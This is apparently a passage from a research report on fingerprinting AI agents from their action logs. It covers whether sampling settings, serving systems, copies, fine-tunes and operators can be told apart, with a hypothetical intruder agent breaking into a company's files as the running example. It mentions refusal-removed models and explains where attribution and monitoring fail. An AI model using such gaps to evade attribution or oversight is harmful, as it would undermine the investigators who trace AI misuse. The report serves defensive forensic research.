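The scores in these studies can't be ranked against each other, because the studies recorded different things and sorted them into different classes.

| Study | What the researchers observed | Classes | Was the harness held fixed? | Could the source be unknown? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues (LIDAR) | Steps and messages in six set sessions | 24 models | Yes, with separate references for each of three harnesses | Yes, in a second test with 16 enrolled models |
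| Zhao and colleagues | Repairs after a tool rejected an input | 6 models | Yes, one harness | No |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues (AgentProv) | Choices between equivalent tools | Same as the claimed model, or different | There was no harness | Yes, but the test can't name it |
| *Agent trajectories as programs* | Steps in archived software repairs | 10 combinations of model and harness | No, four harnesses | No |
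| Ghaleb, first study | Messages, structure and code of pull requests | 5 products | No, one per product | No |
| Ghaleb, *AgenTag* | The same, without self-references | 5 products | No, one per product | Yes |
| Pasquini and colleagues, models | Names and written justifications given to decoys | 15 models | No, but most models ran in the same three | Only if the agent named itself |
| Pasquini and colleagues, harnesses | Effects of the harness on requests to a decoy | 4 harnesses | No, it was what they were identifying | Yes, but the test included none |

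## Does a model keep its fingerprint when its settings change?

A model keeps part of its fingerprint when its settings change, but a classifier trained under the old settings may no longer recognise it. Most experiments so far ran each model in one fixed configuration, so they did not test the effect of changing it. In practice, an operator can rewrite the system prompt or raise the sampling temperature in seconds, and the company serving the model can change its numerical precision or software without telling anyone.

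### How temperature changes a choice

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. The temperature *T* controls how strongly the draw favours high scores. A token with score *z*ᵢ has the probability

*P*(*i*) = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

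where the sum covers all the possible tokens. Suppose that the file company's intruder has just met a refusal, and that its next token decides which of three things it does.

| Action | Score | *T* = 1 | *T* = 0.4 | *T* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Try another route to the folder | 2 | 66.5% | 91.8% | 100% |
| Search the help pages | 1 | 24.5% | 7.5% | 0% |
| Move on to another folder | 0 | 9.0% | 0.6% | 0% |

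At a temperature of zero, the formula would divide by zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score. Over 20 refusals, the intruder would search the help pages about five times at a temperature of 1, but only once or twice at 0.4. Someone comparing action frequencies might then wrongly conclude that the sessions came from two different models. They could also mistake two models for one, because a different model with scores of 5, 2.5 and 0 at a temperature of 1 would choose these actions exactly as often as this one does at 0.4.

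The ranking of the three actions is the same at every temperature above zero. When the temperature changes, an agent's most likely action should therefore be a more reliable clue than the exact proportions. But real actions take many tokens, so temperature can change the ranking of whole actions.

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* includes a small test of temperature on complete runs, in which four models answered 20 questions five times each at every setting. At a temperature of 0, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro always repeated the same sequence of actions. At 0.7, they averaged 1.7 and 2.2 different sequences per question. GPT-5's average rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 2.3 to 3.3. The same increase in temperature evidently reduces consistency much more in some models than in others, so a classifier can't correct for it with the same adjustment for every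 model.

The stated temperature also doesn't always describe what the server does. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro, set to a temperature of 0.7, at first produced identical action sequences in more than 99% of runs. It began to vary only after a change to top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely tokens from sampling.

### Why temperature zero does not make runs identical

Llama's runs differed even at temperature zero, where the software makes no random draw. Rounding is the likely reason. Computers round intermediate results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server usually processes several customers' requests in one batch, and that the batch's size can change the order of the sums. The scores for one request can therefore depend on how many others are processed with it. *How Much Determinism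 Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) notes that a difference in the last digit can swap the top two tokens if they are nearly tied.

The differences are sometimes substantial by the time they reach the output. Wimbauer and colleagues asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The probability of "No" was 62% on one combination of software and hardware and 44% on another.

One changed token can lead to a very different agent run, because it may alter a tool call, whose result goes into the next prompt. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured how often this happens on 80 tasks that required several tool calls. The models ran at temperature zero and received requests one at a time, so that batching could not affect the results. When the server computed every prompt from scratch, repeated runs matched in every token. Letting it reuse stored calculations for the part of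 each prompt it had already processed, as most serving software does by default, changed the run in 36% to 91% of tasks, depending on the configuration. The first difference typically came within the first four of about ten requests.

Longer sessions have more chances to diverge. One model, Qwen2.5-7B, diverged in 37.4% of tasks at 16-bit precision. If every request had the same risk, about 99% of sessions with 100 requests would diverge. The true figure may be lower because the risk seems to be higher in early requests, but two long runs are still unlikely to match at every step.

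Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory, made the divergence worse. With 4-bit weights, Qwen2.5-7B diverged in 82.5% of tasks. When the researchers ran the 4-bit weights through the software routines for 16-bit models, they could no longer detect a difference from the 16-bit result. The instability apparently came mainly from the routines that handle quantised weights, and much less from rounding the weights.

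The fingerprint may still survive, because it describes many choices together and its frequencies may hardly move if the swaps go in both directions. The same researchers saw something like this on a set of maths problems, where reusing stored calculations turned some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that rounding had large effects on tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and negligible effects on those near 0 or 1. A habit that a model follows almost every time should therefore survive a change of server better than a choice it makes about half the time.

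### Instructions and memory

System prompts and memory can change an agent's behaviour more directly. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) describes three changes to Claude Code, its coding agent, that made some users think the model had got worse. On March 4, the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which sets how much the model thinks before it acts. On March 26, it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for more than an hour, deleted the model's earlier reasoning at every turn, leaving the agent without a record of why it had chosen its previous steps. Users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools. On April 16, the company added a line to the system prompt that limited the text between tool calls to 25 words. Together with other prompt changes, this made the agent's code worse.

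Anthropic confirmed that the service supplying the model was unaffected throughout. All three changes were therefore outside the model, yet they altered the kind of behaviour that fingerprints measure. Repetition would show up in an agent's transitions between actions. The word limit would presumably affect the LIDAR features that describe what an agent writes about its plans. An investigator comparing sessions from February and April could easily have concluded that the model was different.

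Anthropic itself had trouble at first distinguishing the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different users on different dates, so the combined effect looked like a vague decline.

### Telling configured models apart

If settings leave traces, software might be able to recognise a model together with its settings. *FLIPS* (Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking models to write random sequences of two symbols, such as 0 and 1 or the words "car" and "sun". Models are bad at this because at most steps they strongly favour one symbol, and which symbol depends on the weights, the prompt and the settings. FLIPS computes 57 statistics from each sequence, including 31 from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and gives them to a classifier.

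The researchers built 237 configured models from 25 base models. Each base model ran at four temperatures without a system prompt, and at temperature 1.0 with each of four system prompts. Some also ran at lower precision, and five had versions with weights edited to remove refusals. From 32 sequences, FLIPS picked the right configured model 77% of the time, compared with about 0.4% for guessing. Accuracy was 60% with 8 sequences and 83% with 64.

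Without a system prompt, FLIPS recognised 97.7% of samples at a temperature of 0.4 and 71.5% at 1.0. Richardeau and colleagues attribute the drop to the extra randomness at higher temperatures. The test design may also explain part of it, because all the versions with system prompts ran at 1.0, so the classifier had more similar versions to confuse at that temperature than at 0.4.

Some prompts were also easier to recognise than others. Recall was 86% for a prompt known to make models more harmful, 57% for one that assigned a conservative persona and 55% for one that assigned a liberal persona. Without a prompt and at a temperature of 1.0, recall was 87% for versions quantised to 4-bit weights and 61% for those quantised to 8-bit weights.

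Most of the errors were between versions of the same base model. FLIPS got the base model wrong only 1% as often as random guessing would, the temperature 5% as often, the precision 19% and the system prompt 25%. Unfamiliar configurations are therefore hard to detect, because they usually closely resemble a known one. When the researchers left 10% of the configured models out of enrolment, FLIPS flagged 41% of the samples from those models, and only 23% of all the samples it flagged were really unfamiliar. In 1,000 samples, of which 96 came from unfamiliar configurations, it would flag about 172, including about 39 of the 96. Detection improved when every unfamiliar configuration differed from all the known ones in at least two respects, with the AUROC rising from 0.69 to 0.85.

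It is unclear whether FLIPS applies to action logs, because it depends on asking for random sequences, which the file company can't do. An agent that accepted the request could still generate the sequence with code. The study does show that changes to the prompt, temperature and precision leave measurable traces in a simple repeated choice. They may leave similar traces in an agent's choice of tools, but that is an untested inference.

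### Recognising the serving system

Wimbauer and colleagues tried to use a model's replies to identify the software and hardware running it. They ran three small models on each of 30 combinations of serving software and graphics processors (GPUs). They chose prompts likely to expose rounding differences, such as yes-or-no questions and requests to recall a rare string of characters. They trained classifiers to identify three parts of the system: the engine that manages requests, the software that calculates attention (in which the model relates each token to earlier ones), and the type of GPU.

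| Part of the system | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.3 to 0.9, same in training | Temperature 0.3 to 0.9, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 76–80% | 38–49% |
| Attention software | 17% | 100% | 46–71% | 30–38% |
| GPU type | 33% | 100% | 58–78% | 34–42% |

When the classifier had trained at one temperature and the target ran at another, it identified the GPU only slightly better than guessing (last column). Other changes reduced accuracy less. When the server handled requests in larger batches than any in the training data, the classifier still identified the engine with 90% to 99% accuracy. Training on several temperatures might recover some of the lost accuracy, as training on two serving programs did for browser agents.

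The method also assumes that the attacker already knows the model and its system prompt, and can build a copy of every candidate system to train on. An investigator would usually lack these advantages, and Wimbauer and colleagues accept that this isn't feasible for the private systems of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The main implication for recognising a model is that moving it to another host can shift its borderline choices in a consistent direction, which repeated sessions on the original host would not reveal.

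### Following a model or noticing a change

Whether sensitivity to settings is useful depends on the user's purpose. Richardeau and colleagues designed FLIPS for regulators, who might approve a chatbot and later want to check that the company still runs the configuration they tested. They compared it with LLMmap, an earlier method designed to recognise a model whatever its settings. LLMmap usually identified the versions without refusals as the original models. This helps catch someone who has stolen a model, but it would let a regulator approve an unsafe one. Even after the researchers retrained LLMmap on the 237 configured models, it was right at most 33% of the time.

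The file company has the opposite need. If its intruder raised the temperature between the two Mondays, a method like FLIPS might correctly identify two configured models, and the security staff might wrongly conclude that the incidents were unrelated. A method that ignores settings would be more likely to connect them, but it would also connect the sessions of any two strangers who ran the same model with different prompts.

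Methods for following models and methods for recognising configured models differ in how they count the variation caused by settings. Suppose a feature has a variance of 100 between models, 60 between settings of one model, and 40 between sessions with the same settings. A method for following models has to count the 60 as variation within a source, so the share of the variance between sources is 100/200, or 0.5. A method for recognising configured models counts it as variation between sources, which raises the share to 160/200, or 0.8. But the higher share makes the task look easier than it is, because there are now many more sources and some are very close together.

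To recognise a model across different settings, an investigator can enrol it under several of them and give more weight to the features that stay the same. Covering every combination would be impractical, because four temperatures, five prompts and three levels of precision already make 60 configurations of each model in each harness.

FLIPS suggests a way to combine the two aims, since it identifies the base model before choosing among that model's configurations. An investigator could likewise report conclusions about the model and its settings separately, for example that two sessions probably came from the same model but that its settings may have changed. For action logs, only conclusions about the model have much experimental support so far.

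### When references go out of date

A reference can also go out of date when the provider changes the model. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it gave for the first token of the reply. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. If changes came at random and at this rate for every service, about 11% of references would be out of date after seven weeks and 35% after six months.

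The rate of suspected changes ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to none at OpenAI in a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. Nearly all of them affected models whose weights anyone can download, which customers might expect to be the most stable. When the researchers asked four of the providers what had happened, two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details.

In a later study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts to which a service gave more than one answer at the lowest temperature. The top answers to these prompts are nearly tied, so even a slight change to the model can alter which answers the service gives. Of 53 services, 8 changed persistently within 23 days. For one of these changes, the provider's public record confirmed that it had started sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different,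 larger model. The eight changes imply a rate of about 2.4 per service per year, which is higher than in the earlier study, but the services and the method were different.

These rates are only a rough guide to how quickly an agent's fingerprint goes out of date. Both methods can detect changes that may be too small to affect which files an agent reads or how it recovers from errors. They also can't distinguish a new model from new serving software. But they would have missed all three changes to Claude Code, because those didn't alter the model service.

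Agents can also change more abruptly than the typists in Parkinson and colleagues' study. Anthropic made and reversed all three changes to Claude Code in less than seven weeks. A reference recorded in February might have fitted poorly in early April and well again in May, so old references are worth keeping alongside new ones.

To decide when to re-enrol a known agent, the investigator regularly runs a small set of fixed tasks on it and compares the results with the stored reference, allowing for the agent's usual variation. If a difference persists for several days, the investigator records a full set of new sessions and stores them with the date, the model version, the harness and the settings. The investigator should then compare an incident from March with the references that were current in March. Hourly monitoring of a service with near ties would cost about $0.52 a year on average,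 but a check that runs complete agent tasks would cost far more.

Re-enrolment is reliable only if the new sessions come from the same model as the old ones. If a provider has quietly substituted another model, an investigator who records new sessions from the same service would store the substitute's behaviour under the original's name. The investigator therefore needs independent evidence of which model is running, such as a provider's record of changes or a downloaded copy of the weights.

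If the file company wants reference sessions from the likely models, it should record them soon after each incident. By the time it has a suspect, the provider may no longer offer the version the intruder used.

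## Can copies, fine-tunes and distilled versions of a model be told apart?

Nobody can tell exact copies of an agent apart by their behaviour if the copies do the same kind of work under the same conditions, no matter how long the logs are. Modified versions of a model are easier to tell apart, because further training changes how a model behaves. In the most detailed experiment on such versions, classifiers told pairs of them apart with accuracy ranging from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to nearly 100%. But those classifiers used the models' written answers, and there is much less evidence about their actions.

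### Why exact copies look the same

A model's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any given history. Suppose that an operator starts two copies of the file company's intruder, with the same weights, prompt, settings and harness, and sends them to similar companies. The probability of a whole trajectory is a product over its steps:

*P*(trajectory) = Π *P*(observation | history) × *π*(action | history)

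The first factor depends on the copy's environment, and the second, *π*, is its policy. If both factors are the same for the two copies, each trajectory is equally likely to come from either copy. Pauses between actions can count as part of the observations, so adding timing to the log doesn't change the argument.

The two copies' logs will usually differ, because the serving software draws tokens at random. But each action is equally likely from either copy, so even a million actions give no evidence of which copy produced them, just as you can't tell two fair dice apart by the numbers they roll. Choosing better features can't help, because every feature is calculated from those same actions.

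Linking sessions fails for the same reason. If nothing carries over from one session to the next, the logged actions in two sessions from one copy have the same joint distribution as those in one session from each of two copies. The file company couldn't tell whether the same copy ran on both Mondays. It also couldn't tell apart the two strangers in the earlier example, who are different operators, if they gave the same instructions.

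The total variation distance measures how far two sources are from this extreme. If *P*(*x*) and *Q*(*x*) are the probabilities that each source produces the trajectory *x*, the distance is

TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*)|

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for sources that never produce the same trajectory. When both sources are equally likely at the start, the best possible test names whichever one gives the observed trajectory the higher probability. The test is wrong when the less probable source was the real one, so its average error is

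½ Σ min(*P*(*x*), *Q*(*x*)) = (1 − TV)/2

In the earlier example, agent A spent 60% of its steps reading, 20% editing and 20% testing, while B spent 40%, 20% and 40%. For a single step, TV is ½ × (0.2 + 0 + 0.2), or 0.2, so even the best test is wrong 40% of the time. For exact copies, TV is 0 and the error is 50%. If one copy does 90% of the work, an investigator can be right 90% of the time by always naming that copy, but the log does not improve on that guess.

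### How many sessions a small difference needs

Two sources that differ even slightly become easier to separate as sessions accumulate. The Bhattacharyya coefficient, which measures overlap, is convenient for working out how quickly this happens:

BC = Σ √(*P*(*x*) *Q*(*x*))

It runs from 0 for sources with no trajectory in common to 1 for identical ones. The smaller of two probabilities is never larger than the square root of their product, so the best test's error is at most BC/2. Over *n* independent sessions the overlaps multiply, which gives

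error ≤ BCⁿ/2

The same coefficient also gives a lower bound on the error of any test, ½(1 − √(1 − BC²ⁿ)). The table shows how many sessions it takes to reach an error of 5%.

| Overlap per session (BC) | Fewest sessions that could be enough | Sessions that are certainly enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 | 22 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 230 |
| 0.999 | 830 | 2,302 |
| 1 | No number | No number |

An investigator with only a handful of incidents could often name the wrong source. With an overlap of 0.9 and two sessions known to come from one source, even the best test would be wrong at least 21% of the time. The formulas assume the investigator knows both distributions exactly. In practice the investigator has to estimate them from enrolment sessions, which adds errors. Sessions from the same evening also provide less evidence, because they aren't independent.

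When Zhao and colleagues asked agents to copy awkward strings, some models' behaviour overlapped only slightly and others' almost completely. Their method picked the right model out of six 65.2% of the time after one string and 92.8% after ten. But from first mistakes alone, it did no better than chance at telling apart the two sizes of Qwen 2.5, as with the Llama pair. Adding the agents' repairs raised accuracy to 97%.

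### Copies in different circumstances

Copies in real use seldom run under identical conditions. One may have notes in its memory from last week's work, while another may run on an older graphics processor or serve a customer who writes longer prompts. Each of these differences changes one of the factors in the product above, and a classifier can learn to use that change to tell the copies apart.

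However, the classifier has then learned about the copy's circumstances, not about the model. If someone swapped the weight files between the two machines, each fingerprint would stay with the same machine, memory and customer, because the files are identical.

Confusing a copy's circumstances with the copy itself can lead to confident mistakes. If a classifier separates two copies by the speed of their servers, and the busy server later becomes quiet and the quiet one busy, the classifier will mislabel most new sessions. An investigator can still use lasting circumstances to link sessions, as long as the conclusion is about the circumstances.

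### Identical twins

Biometrics researchers have a similar problem with identical twins, who have the same genes. *Fingerprint Recognition with Identical Twin Fingerprints* (Tao, Chen and colleagues, 2012) used six impressions of each of four fingers from 83 pairs of twins at a festival in Beijing. Twins' corresponding fingers shared a general pattern, such as a loop or a whorl, 74% of the time, compared with 32% for fingers chosen at random. Yet a commercial matching program, which compares finer points in the ridges, had an equal error rate of 5.8% when the impostor was the person's twin and 5.4% when it was anyone else. A second program had a wider gap, with 8.7% for twins and 5.9% for others.

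The small gap for the commercial program may understate the risk at a strict threshold. The program gave a score above zero to about 0.9% of the comparisons between twins, but to only about 0.01% of those between other people. The 0.9% is about three of 332 comparisons.

Voice is a closer comparison with behaviour because it depends partly on habit. Tao and colleagues cite a study of 49 pairs of twins in which the equal error rate was 1.0% when speakers could claim only their own or their twin's identity, and 0.5% when they could claim anyone's. Twins are harder to tell apart by face. *Facial mark based biometric differentiation of identical twins using dynamic feature enhancement* (2026) reports that most systems rely on facial structure, which is nearly the same in both twins. The paper instead looks at skin marks, which can vary between people with the same genes.

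Identical twins differ from copies of an AI model in two ways. First, twins are only a small share of the population, which Grother, in a presentation on face recognition, puts at about 0.7% in the United States and 0.3% in East Asia. A person with an identical twin usually has only one, whereas a popular model may have thousands of copies running at once. Second, twins' fingers develop separately and keep small differences, but copying a model file adds no individual detail to the new copy.

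Twins share an origin but develop differently, so they are more like two models that developers trained separately from the same starting point.

### What counts as the same model?

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples, which changes some or all of its weights. People edit or fine-tune some models to stop them refusing requests. In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student may start from unrelated weights, so it can behave like the teacher without containing any of the teacher's weights.

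Whether a fine-tuned model should match its original depends on why someone is checking. An owner looking for stolen weights wants a match even if the thief has trained the model further, and most methods for fingerprinting models serve this purpose. Liu and colleagues say an identity check should still work after changes such as fine-tuning and distillation.

A method can reliably detect that two models are related without being able to tell them apart. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, measured how a model's internal state changes from one layer to the next. They compared 14 source models with a pool of 56 from seven families, which included fine-tuned, merged, quantised and distilled versions. Their method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated pairs. But six fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, including ones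 for finance, mathematics and programming, all scored close to 1 for similarity to the original, so the score would give little help in deciding which of them was running. The method also needs access to the model's internal state, which a victim of an intrusion doesn't have.

An investigator may want to know exactly which version was running, perhaps because only one suspect had access to it. A method that ignores fine-tuning then gives the wrong answer, as LLMmap usually did with models whose refusals had been removed.

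If the original model reliably refuses to break into other people's accounts, a log of a successful break-in is some evidence that the intruder was running a version edited in this way. The evidence is weak if the original can also be persuaded to do it, and logs of ordinary work don't contain it.

### Telling relatives apart by what they write

In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) tested how well classifiers can tell models apart as the models become more closely related. They gave each model the same 799 open-ended prompts and trained classifiers on features of the answers, including layout, grammar, choice of words and a numerical summary of the meaning. No prompt appeared in both the training data and the test data, so the classifiers could not succeed by memorising prompts.

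Given a single answer from one of eight models, each from a different family, the classifier that combined all the features identified the right model 81% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The researchers then tested it on pairs of related models, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Pair | Relationship | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 70B | Two sizes | 61% |
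| Qwen3 8B and 14B | Two sizes | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash and its 0731 version | Two releases | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B and Minitron 4B | Teacher and student | 75% |
| Gemma 2 27B and 2B | Teacher and student | 78% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Two sizes | 79% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4 | Same developer | 83% |
| Mistral Small 24B, two versions | Two releases | 94% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B and Minitron 8B | Teacher and student | 99.6% |

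A shared origin evidently doesn't reliably predict how alike two models will look. The distilled models were no harder to tell apart from their teachers than other related models were from each other, and one pair was almost impossible to confuse. The distilled models are also smaller than their teachers and may have had other training, so these figures don't isolate the effect of distillation.

Much of the difference between the teacher's and student's answers lay in presentation. When Modarres and colleagues had another model reword every answer and then removed the formatting, capitals and punctuation, accuracy in telling teacher from student fell to 83% for the Mistral pair, 66% for the Llama pair and 63% for the Gemma pair. An action log would contain little of this presentation.

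Even the lowest accuracy in the table, 61%, corresponds to a usable difference between models. The best possible test on a single answer has an accuracy of (1 + TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two models' answer distributions, so 61% accuracy implies a TV of at least about 0.2. If the classifier's errors were independent and equally common for both models, a majority vote over about 50 answers would be right 95% of the time.

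The researchers also varied the size of the difference directly. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 1,200 maths problems from each of two collections, using LoRA. This technique leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of adjustments to add to them. Because the adjustments are separate, the researchers could apply them at any strength:

*W*(*α*) = *W*₀ + *α* Δ*W*

Here *W*₀ stands for the original weights, Δ*W* for the trained adjustments, and *α* for their strength. The researchers used seven strengths from 0.05 to 1 and compared each version with the original model and with the next weaker version. The table gives the average accuracy of a classifier that used only words and short strings of characters.

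| Model | Against the original | Against the next weaker version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70% | 57% |

Versions became easier to separate from the original as the strength increased. Neighbouring versions of Llama were nearly indistinguishable, as expected from the argument about copies, because their policies are almost the same. The test prompts covered general topics, so fine-tuning on maths apparently changed how the models wrote about other subjects too. This may help an investigator who doesn't know what a suspect's model was fine-tuned to do.

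These results may not carry over to actions, because a task can leave models little room to behave differently. In another test, Modarres and colleagues trained the classifier for the eight unrelated models on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth. It was right 95% of the time when the models had to argue a case or give advice, but only 36% of the time when they had to rewrite a given passage. An agent that has to list a folder and open a file may have even less freedom. If the task hides most of the difference between unrelated models, it could easily hide all of the difference between a model and a light fine-tune of it.

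### Telling relatives apart by what they do

No published study seems to have measured how often an agent's actions alone reveal whether it runs a base model or a fine-tuned version. *When Agents Look the Same* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, measuring how similar agents are when they use tools to do customer-service work.

They first excluded any tool that every model completing a task had used, treating it as mandatory for that task. They then scored how similar the agents' choices of optional tools were, such as whether to look up a reservation again before cancelling it. Two other scores compared the order of actions, such as checking a record after changing it, and how agents passed one tool's output to another. The overall similarity is the average of the three scores.

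The researchers tested how imitation affects these habits by using LoRA to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B on 200 sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek-R1, which had no part in the training, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. General improvement at the work therefore does not fully explain why Qwen became more similar to Claude.

The imitation was uneven. The score for passing information between tools rose from 0.73 to 0.99, though part of that rise probably came from general improvement, since the same score rose when the researchers compared the student with DeepSeek-R1. Agreement with Claude on optional tools rose only from 0.55 to 0.60. A classifier might therefore be able to tell this student from its teacher by which optional tools they use, but Yang and colleagues didn't train one, and a similarity score doesn't give an error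 rate. They also didn't compare the student directly with the Qwen model it started from.

In *Agent trajectories as programs*, the student model's behaviour also differed somewhat from its teacher's, though a difference in their harnesses or tasks could explain part of this.

A closed-set classifier trained only on Claude and the original Qwen could label the Qwen student as Claude if the student's tool use had shifted far enough toward Claude's.

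The opposite mistake is to infer distillation from similarity. Yang and colleagues found that Kimi-K2, in its thinking mode, scored 82.7% for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 scored 83.0%. They interpret this as a sign that Kimi-K2 inherited habits from Claude. But they compared seven models from other developers with both Claude and GPT-5, and all seven were closer to Claude. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards Claude more than Kimi-K2 did. The tasks, or the way most models learn to use tools, could explain at least part of this pattern. The study has no direct evidence about Kimi-K2's training.

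A harness can also make unrelated models behave alike. In a small test on 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the same choices about optional tools 21% of the time in a plain harness and 76% of the time in OpenHands, which includes instructions to combine actions and use efficient tools. An investigator who looked only at the OpenHands sessions might wrongly conclude that the two models had a common origin.

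Fine-tuning could help an investigator if the file company's intruder ran a version of the model that its operator had trained and never shared. Recognising that version would amount to recognising someone with access to its weights. The company would have no reference sessions for the private model, but it could compare its two Monday sessions with each other and with sessions from the public model in the same harness. That check would fail if the fine-tuning had changed the agent's actions as little as the weakest adjustments changed Llama's answers.

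## Can separate sessions be linked to one deployment?

Researchers have linked sessions from one source better than chance in simulations, but no published experiment appears to have tried this with independent operators who run the same model in the same harness. A fingerprint of the model or harness can't distinguish these operators, so any method has to rely on differences in the tasks, instructions, memory, tools, schedule and hosting that each operator adds. If none of these differ, no method can tell the operators' sessions apart.

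### What an operator adds

The table gives an example of each trace the file company might find on both Mondays, and a reason two strangers might also leave it.

| Trace | Possible sign on both Mondays | How strangers could share it |
|---|---|---|
| Recurring tasks | The intruder looks for invoices | Invoices interest many thieves |
| Operator's instructions | It counts the files it has copied | Both operators downloaded the same prompt |
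| Stored memory | The second intruder avoids the first one's mistakes | Somebody published the weakness |
| Choice of tools | It exports the folder as a backup | The harness offers the same tools to everyone |
| Working hours | It starts at about 2 a.m. | Many people schedule jobs overnight |
| Response times | The pauses have similar lengths | One provider serves both operators |

An agent that remembers one session may act differently in the next, and that difference can help link the two. On the first Monday, the intruder made two failed attempts before it exported the backup. If it remembered this, it would start with the backup on the second Monday. Software that looks for similar steps would count the missing attempts as evidence against a link, but a human reader might see them as a sign that the intruder remembered the first session.

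The best evidence on how instructions affect an agent's behaviour comes from Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. Many of its agents run in a harness called OpenClaw, where operators write files that set each agent's personality, its posting rules and what it carries over between sessions (*When Agents Talk*, 2026). Wilson, Dang and colleagues ran 13 such agents for a week, with about 400 sessions each (*Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, 2026). Among agents that differed only in their personality file, the one told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, and one designed to explain things averaged 261. When only the model differed, the averages ranged from 92 to 216 words.

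However, the researchers had written the personalities to be as different as possible. Four other agents kept the default personality and the same model but had different rules on memory and how freely to act. They averaged 66 to 93 words, and an agent with the default rules averaged 92. Operators who make modest changes to the defaults may therefore be hard to tell apart, at least by the length of their agents' writing.

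An agent's writing also slightly resembles its owner's. *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (2026) compared 10,659 Moltbook agents with their human owners and found a correlation of 0.14 for average text length. The strongest correlation for any feature of style was 0.17, for the use of capital letters. Both correlations are far too weak to identify an individual owner.

Posting times may not reveal that an agent runs on a schedule, even though OpenClaw wakes its agents on one. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) proposes to recognise scheduled agents by the regularity of the gaps between their posts. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean, and a value below 0.5 counts as regular. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the busiest agents and found that 99 had values above 0.7.

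The measure may be part of the problem. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours and posts five comments ten seconds apart. Its schedule is regular, but four out of five gaps between comments last ten seconds and the fifth lasts nearly four hours, which gives a value of about 2. An investigator would do better to compare session start times.

Some traits are too common to distinguish one deployment from another. *Stinging the Swarm* (2026) analyses 2,400 hostile agent sessions on a decoy industrial controller. Every agent read data before trying to change anything, and all used the same family of Python software. Matching sessions on these traits would link all 2,400, whether one operator had run them or many. The agents also gave names for their operators and organisations, but the names were invented.

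### Impostors on UNIX accounts

Schonlau, DuMouchel and colleagues (2001) studied a similar problem with people. In *Computer Intrusion*, they tested whether the commands from a UNIX account can reveal that someone other than its owner is using it. They recorded 15,000 commands from each of about 70 people. To protect privacy, they kept only the name of each command, without details such as file names.

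They randomly chose 50 of these people as targets and used the first 5,000 commands from each for enrolment. They divided the rest into blocks of 100 and inserted blocks from the other 20 people at random points. The 40 resulting intrusions made up 4.7% of the test data, and nobody analysing the data knew where they were. The "impostors" were doing their own ordinary work, so they could be detected only by how their normal commands differed from the target's.

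The table shows how the six methods performed. *Masquerade Detection Using Truncated Command Lines* (Maxion and Townsend, 2002) later tested the method in the last row on the same data.

| Method | What it checks | Impostor blocks detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Commands that are new for this user or rare among all users | 39.4% | 1.4% |
| Bayes one-step Markov | Which command follows which | 69.3% | 6.7% |
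| Hybrid multistep Markov | Longer sequences of commands | 49.3% | 3.2% |
| Compression | Whether new commands repeat old patterns | 34.2% | 5.0% |
| Sequence-match | The closest match among past sequences of ten | 36.8% | 3.7% |
| IPAM | How well past habits predict the next command | 41.1% | 2.7% |
| Naive Bayes | How often this user and others use each command | 61.5% | 1.3% |

Schonlau and colleagues aimed for false alarms on only 1% of genuine blocks, but every method produced more. When they later adjusted all six methods to a 1% false alarm rate, the methods caught 15% to 30% of intrusions within the first 100 commands. After about 1,000 commands, most had caught 40% to 50%.

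Maxion and Townsend also investigated the errors by treating each of the 50 people as an impostor on everyone else's account. The most successful impostor went undetected in 67% of blocks. About 70% of that person's enrolment data consisted of sequences that at least ten people shared, compared with 35% for the whole group. One shared sequence, 49 commands long, appeared in the data of 18 people. The likely source was scripts built into the system, which ran the same commands for everyone.

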